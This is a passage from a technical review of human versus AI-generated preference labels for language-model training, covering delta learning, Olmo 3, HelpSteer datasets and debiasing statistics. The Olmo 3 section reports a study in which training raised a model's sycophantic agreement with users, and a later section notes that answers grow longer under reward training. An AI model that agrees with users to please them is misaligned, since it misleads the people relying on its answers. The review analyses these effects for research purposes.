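The first difference is size, with 271,409 pairs in the mix and about 10,000 in HelpSteer2. Lambert and colleagues found that scores rose as they added pairs with new prompts, but adding more pairs from the same prompts made no difference on average. HelpSteer2's smaller size alone would probably have lowered its score somewhat.

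Some pairs in Tülu 3's preference mix include an answer from the Tülu SFT model, and the researchers found that adding such pairs improved the policy. HelpSteer2 contains no answers from Tülu 3, so its pairs can't correct that model's tendencies in the same way.

Lambert and colleagues picked the mix because it scored well. They tried many combinations of prompt sources, and the 14 they list have average scores between 60.5 and 62.3. Choosing the best of many runs favours combinations that scored well on those benchmarks by chance, and nobody tuned HelpSteer2 in this way.

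The datasets differ greatly in size but may be closer in cost. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of GPT-4o's labels for Tülu 3 at about $10,000. At a dollar or more per human preference, the price in Lambert's book, the same money would buy at most 10,000 human labels, roughly the size of HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 probably cost more than that, because several people rated each sample. For a developer with a fixed budget, the win is a fair result, and it agrees with the matched-cost experiment by Banerjee and colleagues, where a small budget achieved far more when spent on synthetic data. But it doesn't show that GPT-4o judges any given pair better than a person would.

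#### Regenerating existing datasets

Lambert and colleagues also ran the prompts from three preference datasets, HelpSteer2, UltraFeedback and MultiPref, through their own pipeline. Policies trained on the regenerated data did better than those trained on the original data.

Regeneration holds the prompts fixed, which makes it a better test than comparing whole datasets. But the pipeline replaced the answers as well as the labels, and its newer models probably write better answers. UltraFeedback's original labels came from GPT-4, so its improvement can't be due to replacing people. HelpSteer2 must have gained some of the same benefit, so the experiment can't show whether replacing its human labels helped, hurt or made no difference. He and colleagues varied one ingredient at a time and found that better answer pairs added more than better labels.

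A simple extra run would have separated the effects. The researchers could have kept HelpSteer2's original answers and had GPT-4o relabel them.

### Pairs with no labeler at all

Geng and colleagues went further and removed the judge from the Tülu 3 recipe. They had Qwen 2.5 3B write every chosen answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B write every rejected one. Neither model is strong. The 3B model has about the same average score as Tülu 3's SFT model, and the 1.5B model scores 11 points lower.

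The researchers propose that preference training can improve a model using answers no better than its own, as long as one answer in each pair is better than the other. They call this the delta learning hypothesis, where the "delta" is the difference in quality. Copying the better answer would not help, because the model can already do as well.

In a toy experiment, DPO trained a model in the direction of a preference, toward more headings rather than fewer, and the effect went far beyond anything in the data. The researchers treated the number of bold section headings as the quality to improve. Llama 3.2 3B normally writes 5.9 per answer. Fine-tuning it on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Using DPO to prefer three headings over two raised the average to 81.1, with a heading on nearly every word. Reversing the preference cut the average to 1.1, and pairing answers with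 equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged.

#### Why a weaker pair can teach a stronger model

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier. Each model is a direction θ that sorts points *x* into classes 0 and 1 by which side of a boundary they fall on. Its accuracy depends only on α, the cosine of the angle between θ and the correct direction. A stronger teacher labels each point $y_c$, and a weaker teacher labels it $y_r$. Training pushes the student towards $y_c$ and away from $y_r$.

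Where the teachers agree, the two pushes cancel. Where they disagree, the student's direction moves by an amount proportional to $(y_c - y_r)\,x$. If the points are spread evenly in all directions, these moves average out to a shift along

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

The part of this shift that points the correct way equals $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$. It is positive whenever the stronger teacher really is stronger, even if both teachers are worse than the student. The remaining part of the shift comes from the teachers' mistakes. Given enough dimensions and a suitable amount of training, the student improves with high probability if

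$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\, s > 0$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the student's own cosine and *s* measures how closely the difference between the teachers' mistakes lines up with the student's mistakes. If their mistakes are unrelated, *s* is close to zero in high dimensions, and the condition holds.

If the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers 70% and 60%, the cosines are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, and the first term is about 0.10. If the student is right 95% of the time, the first term drops to 0.007, so even a slight overlap between the student's mistakes and the teachers' can cancel the benefit. Language models learn from much of the same text and probably share many mistakes. The proof therefore explains how delta learning can work, but doesn't guarantee that the method will keep working as policies improve.

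#### Model size against GPT-4o on the same answers

Geng and colleagues trained the Tülu 3 SFT model with DPO on several datasets and averaged its scores on 11 benchmarks:

| Chosen and rejected answers | Who decided | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | Model size | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | Model size | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B | GPT-4o | 62.9 |
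| Tülu 3 mix | GPT-4o | 63.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | Model size | 63.4 |

Ai2's closest test of changing only the labeler compared GPT-4o with the model-size rule on the same pairs of Qwen answers. The two labelers agreed on 80.5% of the pairs, and the resulting policies scored half a point apart on average. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels scored higher on truthfulness questions (62.4 against 57.7) and lower on mathematics (40.6 against 42.6).

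In Geng and colleagues' experiment, reversing about one label in five barely changed the result. In AlpacaFarm, flipping a quarter of the labels at random eliminated the gain from preference training, but that experiment used only 10,000 pairs, whereas Geng and colleagues used all the Tülu 3 prompts.

The benchmarks mostly measure knowledge, mathematics, coding and following instructions, and a larger model is usually better at all of these. Model size would be a poor guide to tone or to how cautious an answer should be. Both Qwen models had also been post-trained, so the pairs may still reflect some human judgement.

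Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o score the answers from 1 to 5. The policy improved as the gap in scores grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Two pairings made the policy worse than the SFT model. Both used the 72-billion-parameter model's answers as the chosen ones, with the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model's answers as the rejected ones. The researchers suspect that when both answers are much better than the policy's own, DPO can lower the probability of good behaviour along with the bad.

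*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found that smaller policies benefit less from preference data when a single pair of models supplies all the answers. On Qwen 2 1.5B, the preference mix made for Olmo 2 raised the average over seven benchmarks by 3.2 points, while data from each of five model pairs raised it by 0.15 to 1.3. On Gemma 2 2B, the mix added 3.8 points, a pair of Qwen 3 models with 4 and 0.6 billion parameters added 1.6, and a pair with 32 and 0.6 billion added 0.3. The shortfall also appeared on the Olmo 2 model the mix was designed for, so a poor match between model and data can't explain it. Ai2 makes its mixes by having an AI judge compare answers from many models, and either the judge or the variety of models could explain the difference.

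### Olmo 3

Ai2 used delta learning at full scale for its next family of models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a reasoning version, Think, and a chat version, Instruct. For Think, the researchers collected 200,000 prompts and had Qwen 3 32B write the chosen answers and Qwen 3 0.6B the rejected ones.

They dropped the judge for two reasons. First, further fine-tuning on Qwen 3 32B's answers made the model worse, which suggested that copying had reached its limit, and preference pairs gave them another way to use the same answers. Second, the UltraFeedback method needs a varied pool of models, and few models with openly available reasoning existed.

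For Instruct, the researchers kept an AI judge for part of the data. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the dataset contains 125,000 delta pairs, 125,000 pairs that a GPT model judged and 10,000 pairs of longer conversations. Ai2's researchers report that the delta and judged pairs brought complementary gains. These are scores before and after DPO on some of their benchmarks:

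| Benchmark | Think 7B | Instruct 7B | Instruct 32B (version 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 94.4 → 92.4 | 65.1 → 79.6 | 74.4 → 86.6 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 57.6 → 62.7 | 7.2 → 20.4 | 8.2 → 23.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 → 75.1 | 20.0 → 18.8 | 35.4 → 49.6 |
| IFEval (instructions a program can check) | 77.9 → 75.9 | 81.7 → 82.0 | 87.7 → 87.3 |
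| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, AI-graded) | 43.9 → 50.6 | 21.8 → 43.3 | 42.2 → 69.7 |
| Safety | 65.8 → 67.7 | 89.5 → 89.9 | 92.1 → 88.9 |

The gains are large for Instruct, smaller and mixed for Think, and no person labelled any of the delta pairs. But Sharma and colleagues' warning about weak SFT baselines applies here. Qwen 3 32B is much better at maths than the 7B Instruct model was after SFT, so some of the improvement may be ability passed from Qwen to the Instruct model. The table also doesn't measure what human labels would have added, because Ai2 had no human-labelled version of the data.

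The August 2026 study found that the two main kinds of pair differed in their effect on sycophantic agreement, the tendency of a model to go along with what the user says. The benchmarks do not measure this tendency. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone led to a lower rate than training on the delta pairs alone.

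The bold-heading experiment suggests why. Training on delta pairs rewards every difference between the two models, including unintended ones, and DPO can make a small difference much larger than it is in the data. If the larger Qwen model agrees with users slightly more often, the policy may learn to agree far more often. An AI judge reads each answer and can at least sometimes prefer the less agreeable one. A careful person could too, although many people like to hear that they are right. The increase in agreement is the clearest measured drawback of dropping the labeler, and a comparison of average benchmark scores would have missed it.

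### NVIDIA's human labels

While Ai2 moved away from human comparisons, NVIDIA collected more of them. *HelpSteer2* (2024) presents about 10,000 samples that people rated on five attributes. The researchers trained reward models to predict the five ratings instead of a single preference.

A reward model built on Llama 3 70B and trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8 on RewardBench. The same base model scored more than 9.7% lower when trained on hh-rlhf, the Open Assistant dataset or the original HelpSteer. People labelled all four datasets, so the gap can't be explained by a difference between human and AI labels. The difference between two human-labelled datasets can be larger than most of the measured differences between human and AI labels. The datasets also differ in prompts and answers, so labelling may explain only part of the gap.

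The base model also mattered. NVIDIA's much larger Nemotron-4 340B reached 92.0 with the same 10,000 samples. *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) explains that the company then used this reward model to rank answers and filter data while training Nemotron-4 340B Instruct. A few thousand human-labelled prompts therefore influenced how a very large amount of other material was judged. *Skywork-Reward-V2* takes a similar approach.

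Licensing may be another reason to pay for human labels. NVIDIA's researchers compared HelpSteer2 with other permissively licensed datasets, and a company may not be free to train a commercial model on GPT-4's output. Such a company might prefer human labels even if GPT-4's were equally good.

The successor, HelpSteer3-Preference, has four times as many samples. Reward models trained on it scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model detects subtle errors and ignores style, and 73.7% on JudgeBench, which pairs correct and incorrect answers to hard questions. Wang and colleagues report that these scores were about 10 points higher than those of earlier reward models. Both tests depend less on an AI's preferences than RewardBench does, which makes the lead more convincing. But the earlier reward models differ in size, starting model and training data, so the human labels can't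 explain all of the lead.

Wang and colleagues also trained judges that write out their reasoning. They gave each judge the labelling guidelines and used reinforcement learning to reward accurate predictions of the preference and of how helpful each answer was. To tune policies, they sampled four answers to each prompt and trained on the reward model's scores.

### Comparing the two approaches

| Project | Labeler | Size | Answers | Yardstick |
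|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B (Ai2) | GPT-4o for most pairs | 271,409 pairs | Pool of models, including Tülu's own SFT model | Policy's average on benchmarks |
| Delta learning (Ai2) | None; the larger model's answer wins | Same prompts as Tülu 3 | Two small models from one family | Policy's average on 11 benchmarks |
| Olmo 3 Think (Ai2) | None; the larger model's answer wins | 200,000 prompts | Qwen 3 32B and 0.6B | Policy's scores on benchmarks |
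| Olmo 3 Instruct (Ai2) | GPT for 125,000 pairs, none for 125,000 | 260,000 pairs | Qwen 3 32B and 0.6B for the delta pairs | Policy's scores on benchmarks |
| HelpSteer2 (NVIDIA) | People | About 10,000 samples | Existing answers | Reward-model accuracy on RewardBench |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (NVIDIA) | People, three to five per sample | 40,476 samples | 17 models | Reward-model accuracy on RM-Bench and JudgeBench |

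The headline results leave the question open because Ai2 measured policies and NVIDIA measured reward models. A reward model that scores ten points higher may not produce a better policy, as Ivison and colleagues found with their pooled reward model. Ai2's averages cover many skills that people don't need to judge, so they may barely reflect the qualities that NVIDIA hires people to assess.

In one earlier comparison of the two approaches, the Skywork researchers trained the same reward model on each dataset in turn, and HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback gave nearly equal results. This fits the near-tie between HelpSteer and the small parts of UltraFeedback.

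### Preference data in recipes from 2026

By 2026, NVIDIA was combining human labels with an AI judge. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) takes its preference data from the recipe for Nemotron 3 Nano, an NVIDIA model from late 2025. The data consist of HelpSteer3, a synthetic safety set, and the commercially usable part of a collection of 140,000 Arena votes. The reward model is Qwen 3 235B, which the researchers trained as a reasoning judge with the HelpSteer3 method.

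During reinforcement learning, the policy writes several answers to each prompt, and the judge compares every pair, so eight answers require 28 comparisons. The researchers also adjust the reward for length and give a bonus to concise answers that are good enough, because answers would otherwise tend to grow longer during training.

Human judgement therefore enters this recipe through the judge, as it does in the judge-training projects. The researchers adopted the data and the judge together, so they did not test the labeler directly. Isolating the human contribution would take two more runs, one with the same Qwen judge trained on AI labels for HelpSteer3's pairs and one with the Qwen model judging without any extra training. Melikidze and colleagues found that Qwen 3 235B was already a capable judge when they chose it as their labeler, so the gain from HelpSteer3's human labels could be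 anywhere from large to negligible.

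## The statistics of combining a few human labels with many AI labels

A developer with a small set of human labels and a large set of AI labels must decide how much weight to give each. Survey statisticians have long faced the same problem when they have careful measurements for a few cases and rough predictions for all. Their methods show how much the AI labels can add and what the developer has to know before using them.

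### Why more AI labels don't remove a bias

Suppose a developer wants to estimate how often people prefer answer A to answer B on some type of prompt, and the true rate is close to 50%. The expected squared error of an estimate from *n* labels has two parts:

$$\text{squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

where *p* is the rate at which the labeler picks A. The second part is random error, which shrinks as *n* grows. The bias, the distance between the labeler's long-run rate and the true one, does not.

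| Labels | Bias² | Random error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 human | 0 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |
| 100 human | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 100,000 AI, off by 5 points | 0.0025 | 0.0000025 | 0.0025 |
| 1,000 human and 100,000 AI, equal weight | 0.00245 | 0.0000025 | 0.00245 |

The 100,000 AI labels are no better than 100 human labels. Pooling all the labels with equal weight is about ten times worse than discarding the AI labels, because 99% of the pool is biased. In Lee and colleagues' combined run on Reddit summaries, which had about one AI label per human label, the AI labels had much less influence and did no detectable harm.

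An unlimited supply of AI labels with a 10-point bias gives an estimate as accurate as 25 human labels would, and with a 1-point bias, as accurate as 2,500. The developer needs to know the size of the bias, and measuring it takes human labels. Knowing only its rough size helps a little. Suppose a developer with 1,000 human labels knew that the AI labels were off by about 5 points, but not in which direction. The best weight for the AI average would be 9%, and the squared error would fall from 0.00025 to 0.00023, the same as adding 100 human labels.

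The example assumes that the human labels are unbiased, which is true only if the labelers are a fair sample of the people whose preferences matter.

### Measuring the bias and subtracting it

The developer can do better by having the AI judge also label the 1,000 pairs that people labelled. The difference between the two sets of labels on those pairs is an estimate of the bias, direction included. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned this idea into a general method. Let *Z* be 1 when a person prefers A and 0 otherwise, and let $\hat Z$ be the AI's label for the same pair. With *n* human-labelled pairs and *N* others, the corrected estimate is

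$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \hat Z_j - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat Z_i - Z_i)$$

Suppose the judge prefers A on 58% of the 100,000 pairs. On the 1,000 pairs that people also labeled, the judge prefers A 57% of the time and people prefer it 52% of the time. The judge's measured bias is 5 points, so the corrected estimate of how often people prefer A is 53%.

The estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, but its random error depends on the judge:

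$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat Z - Z)}{n} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat Z)}{N}$$

With many AI labels the second term almost vanishes. To see the size of the first, suppose that people and the judge each pick A half the time and that the judge's errors go in both directions equally often. Then $\operatorname{Var}(\hat Z - Z)$ is simply the rate at which the judge and people disagree, while the variance of a human label is 0.25. So at 75% agreement the corrected estimate is exactly as noisy as the human labels alone, and at 60% it is noisier. (A 5-point bias in the judge barely changes these figures.)

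Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by multiplying both AI terms by a weight λ and choosing the λ that gives the least random error. A useless judge gets a weight near zero, which leaves the human average. In the balanced example, the best λ equals the correlation between AI and human labels, ρ = 2 × agreement − 1, and the human labels count for 1/(1 − ρ²) times their number:

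| Agreement with people | 1,000 human labels are worth, λ = 1 | 1,000 human labels are worth, best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 625 | 1,040 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 1,330 |
| 90% | 2,500 | 2,780 |

These gains are modest for 100,000 free labels, and disagreement between people limits them further. On the Reddit summaries, where agreement can reach only about 85%, the correction can at most roughly double the value of the human labels. Gemini's 68% agreement with Arena voters would make 1,000 human labels worth about 1,150.

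With very few human labels, the correction can make the estimate worse, because the developer has to estimate λ from those labels too. *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives a rule of thumb for a version that splits the human labels in two to estimate λ. The correction helps only if the correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{n/2-2}$. That threshold is 0.04 with 1,000 human labels, or about 52% agreement in the balanced example, and 0.35 with 20 labels, or about 68%. The rule comes from normally distributed data, so it is only a rough guide for yes-or-no labels.

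### When the human-labelled pairs are unusual

The correction assumes that the human-labelled pairs are a random sample of all the pairs. Suppose the judge overstates the preference for A by 2 points on 80,000 easy pairs and by 17 points on 20,000 hard ones, an average of 5 points. If people label only hard pairs, the developer subtracts 17 points instead of 5, and the corrected estimate is 12 points too low, a larger error than the original bias. Selective labelling methods deliberately break this assumption, as in *RLTHF*, which sends doubtful pairs to people.

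*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) describes corrections that work when the developer knows each pair's chance of being selected for human labeling. For example, people could label 800 random hard pairs (4% of them) and 200 random easy pairs (0.25%). Each hard pair then counts 25 times and each easy pair 400 times, which brings the estimated bias back to 5 points. Every kind of pair must have some chance of being labeled by a person, including those where the developer trusts the AI labels, because otherwise the developer can't measure how often those labels are wrong.

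Another mistake is to use the same human labels both to develop the judge and to correct for its errors. If a developer chooses the judge's prompt because it agrees with 1,000 human labels, or trains the judge on them, the judge will look more accurate on those pairs than on others, and the correction will be too small. Song and colleagues tested this kind of reuse on housing price predictions and found that it made the confidence intervals too narrow. The usual solution is to split the labels into, say, five parts, train the judge on four and measure its errors on the fifth, then repeat until each part has been held out once.

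No correction helps if the chance that a pair keeps its label depends on the label itself. Song and colleagues found that every method they tested was then biased, including using human labels alone. HelpSteer3's filter has this problem if the goal is to learn what people in general prefer, because it discards samples based on how much the labelers disagreed.

### From one rate to a trained policy

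A preference rate is one number, so 1,000 human labels can measure its bias well. Training a reward model requires estimating many more numbers. Liu and colleagues show that, with the language model's internal features held fixed, it amounts to logistic regression on the difference between two answers' features. LLaMA 7B has 4,096 of these features and LLaMA 70B has 8,192. The judge may favour long answers on medical questions and short ones on coding questions, and a single average doesn't measure either bias. A developer therefore can't use the 1/(1 − ρ²) figures to work out how many human labels a reward model or a policy needs.

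Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same correction to the training objective itself. They assume *n* human-labelled pairs and a larger number *N* of AI-labelled ones, and have the AI judge label the human pairs as well. If ℓ(*Z*) is the DPO loss on a pair with label *Z*, their debiased DPO minimises

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \ell(\hat Z_j) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\left[\ell(\hat Z_i) - \ell(Z_i)\right]$$

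The bracket is zero when the judge and the person agree on a pair, and otherwise equals the score gap between the answer the person chose and the one the judge chose. In the South African president example, the two losses differed by this gap, which was 0.8. Subtracting the difference rewards the policy for widening the gap in the person's favour.

The weight $w_i$ is needed because the human-labelled answers may come from different models than the AI-labelled ones. It is the probability that the model that wrote the AI-labelled answers would write both answers in the pair, divided by the same probability for the model that wrote the human-labelled answers. Pairs typical of the AI-labelled data therefore count for more.

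#### The guarantee and its assumptions

Xia and colleagues prove that the policy's average reward falls short of the best possible policy's by at most an amount of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\beta\varepsilon}\left(\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}} + \sqrt{\nu}\,\lVert \hat w - w\rVert\right)$$

Here *v* measures how flexible the policy is, ν is the rate at which the judge and people disagree, β is the constant from the DPO objective, and ε is a lower bound on the probabilities and weights. More AI labels shrink the first term. The middle term depends on the human labels, and a more accurate judge shrinks it, so the developer needs fewer human labels. The last term comes from error in estimating the weights and disappears when the developer knows them.

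Xia and colleagues say that the AI labels improve the human-label term from $\sqrt{v/n}$ to $\sqrt{v\nu/n}$. This bound leaves out constants, so it doesn't establish the fourfold gain in human labels that the formula would suggest at 25% disagreement. In the one-rate example, the untuned correction has a squared error of ν/*n* and human labels alone have 0.25/*n*, so the gain at 25% disagreement is zero.

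The proof also depends on assumptions that are hard to meet in language model training:

| Assumption | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| One reward function, which the policy can represent, explains people's choices | Groups of people want different answers |
| Answer probabilities and the weights stay above a fixed floor ε | The probability of a long answer is tiny, and small differences multiply |
| The policy has limited flexibility *v* | A language model has billions of parameters |
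| The judge rarely disagrees with people | Two people often disagree on open-ended tasks |
| The human comparisons are independent | Selection rules use earlier labels to choose later pairs |

The second row makes it difficult to reuse human labels from an old dataset. If one model gives each word a probability 10% higher than another does, the ratio of their probabilities for a 100-word answer is about 14,000. A few pairs would then dominate the correction.

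The third row matters especially for the corrected loss. Ordinary DPO loss can't go below zero, but the corrected loss can fall without limit as a disputed gap widens. A policy that can memorise single pairs could keep lowering the loss by widening those gaps, without learning anything about other prompts. Stopping early may prevent this. Xia and colleagues trained for only two or three epochs (passes through the data) on summaries and sentiment.

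They also offer a version built on IPO, which doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model because it directly estimates how often people would prefer the policy's answers to the SFT model's. When AI labels far outnumber human ones, this version has the smallest error that any well-behaved estimator can reach. That result requires the estimated preference probabilities to converge to people's actual preference probabilities. A fixed judge with a lasting bias would not meet this condition without further correction.

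### What the experiments tested

In their main experiments, Xia and colleagues simulated an AI judge by randomly flipping 40% of the labels in datasets with trusted labels. They then simulated human labelling by restoring the true labels on a random 20% of pairs. In a further test, they used a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, as the AI judge and a larger one, Qwen3 30B, in place of human labellers. The two models' labels matched on 62% of pairs.

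The table shows the policies' win rates at their least random sampling setting, measured against the SFT model for sentiment and against the dataset's own answers for the other tasks.

| Task | Source of the bad labels | SFT | DPO, all labels equal | Debiased DPO | DPO, all labels true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | Random flips | – | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Reddit summaries | Random flips | 47.8% | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
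| Dialogue (hh-rlhf) | Random flips | 44.0% | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue (hh-rlhf) | Weak AI judge | 48.3% | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

Random flips are noise, not label bias, so they are fairly easy to correct. On dialogue, debiased DPO closed 92% of the gap between equal weighting and fully true labels when the errors were random, but only 60% when they came from a real judge. Only the last row of the table has systematic disagreement, and in that row the same model supplied the "human" labels and graded the results.

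The experiments also lack the most useful baseline, a policy trained on the restored 20% alone. That policy might have done nearly as well, because in the one-rate example a judge that agrees with people 60% of the time adds only about 4% to the value of the human labels. The corrected loss also gives each human-labelled pair several times the weight of an AI-labelled one. As with the repeated human labels in *RLTHF*, some of the gain may come from the extra weight and not from removing the bias.

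The IPO results support the same conclusion. On summaries with flipped labels, the corrected version won 71.7% of comparisons, against 66.2% for the same training without correction. But an existing offline form of IPO, also without correction, won 73.1%. Adding a separate estimate from the human-labelled pairs, which increases their influence, raised the corrected version to 77.6%. In another test, one language model stood in for the AI judge and a second for the human labellers, and the two agreed on 78% of pairs. There the correction added 1.4 points and the extra human weight another 3.4, but training on true labels alone was still 1.9 points better.

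*DeDPO* (2026) applies a similar correction to diffusion models, which mostly generate images, and reports results that match or exceed training on fully human-labelled data. Removing bias can explain matching results, because the corrected loss estimates the loss that full human labelling would have given. Noise in the human labels might explain the better results, which removing bias alone can't, as it probably did in *RLTHF*.

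### Splitting a fixed budget

These corrections assume that the developer already has both kinds of label. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, asked how many of each to buy. They set notional prices of $1 for a high-quality label and $0.10 for a weak one. The weak labels came from Qwen 1.5 0.5B, a very small model. They trained Llama 3 8B on the weak labels and then on the high-quality ones.

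The tasks were yes-or-no versions of standard language tests, including questions about science, everyday social situations and how a passage continues. Averaged over five of them, the best way to spend the money depended on the budget:

- **Up to $64**, weak labels alone were best. The developer can't afford enough labels of either kind, and each dollar buys more learning as ten weak labels than as one good one.
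- **From $256 to $512**, a mixture was best. Weak labels had taught the model most of what they could, but the budget was too small to train on good labels alone.
- **From about $1,024**, high-quality labels alone were best, or very nearly.

More detailed results for three of the tasks show that the best share of weak labels fell as the budget grew. At $257, the best accuracy was 77%, with about 90% of the labels weak. Weak labels are so cheap that these used only about half of the money. At $1,025, the best accuracy was 82%, with 30% weak labels, which used about 4% of the money. At $4,097, it was 87%, with no weak labels. Using the good labels on the examples where the model was least certain raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at $257 but made no difference at the larger budgets.

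The matched-cost experiment by Banerjee and colleagues fits this pattern on dialogue, where human pairs overtook synthetic ones for two of three models, but only at the larger budget. Splitting that budget between human and synthetic pairs didn't help, as one would expect beyond the range where mixtures work. On summaries, human pairs never caught up, so the budget at which higher-quality pairs do better depends heavily on the task.

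The range also depends on the model. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, 256 or even 1,024 good labels did not reliably elicit Llama 3 8B's knowledge, but they elicited most of Llama 3 70B's. GPT-4o mini reached 92% with about ten good labels, though Mallen and Belrose caution that its earlier post-training may have made the test especially easy. Better weak labels made mixtures less useful, because weak labels alone then did nearly as well.

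The prices leave out the cost of the 8,000 correct labels that Mallen and Belrose used to train the weak labeler. At $1 each, those labels would have cost more than the largest budget in their study. A developer who can use a ready-made AI judge avoids that expense, but one who has to train a judge for a specialised task may not.

The results may also apply less well to preference training. Each question had a correct answer, and Mallen and Belrose argue that the models had already learned most of these answers, so a few labels only had to train them to report what they had learned. A pretrained model may have learned far less about what a particular group of people likes. Mallen and Belrose also did not test tasks where the model writes an answer instead of choosing one, and they expect those to be harder.
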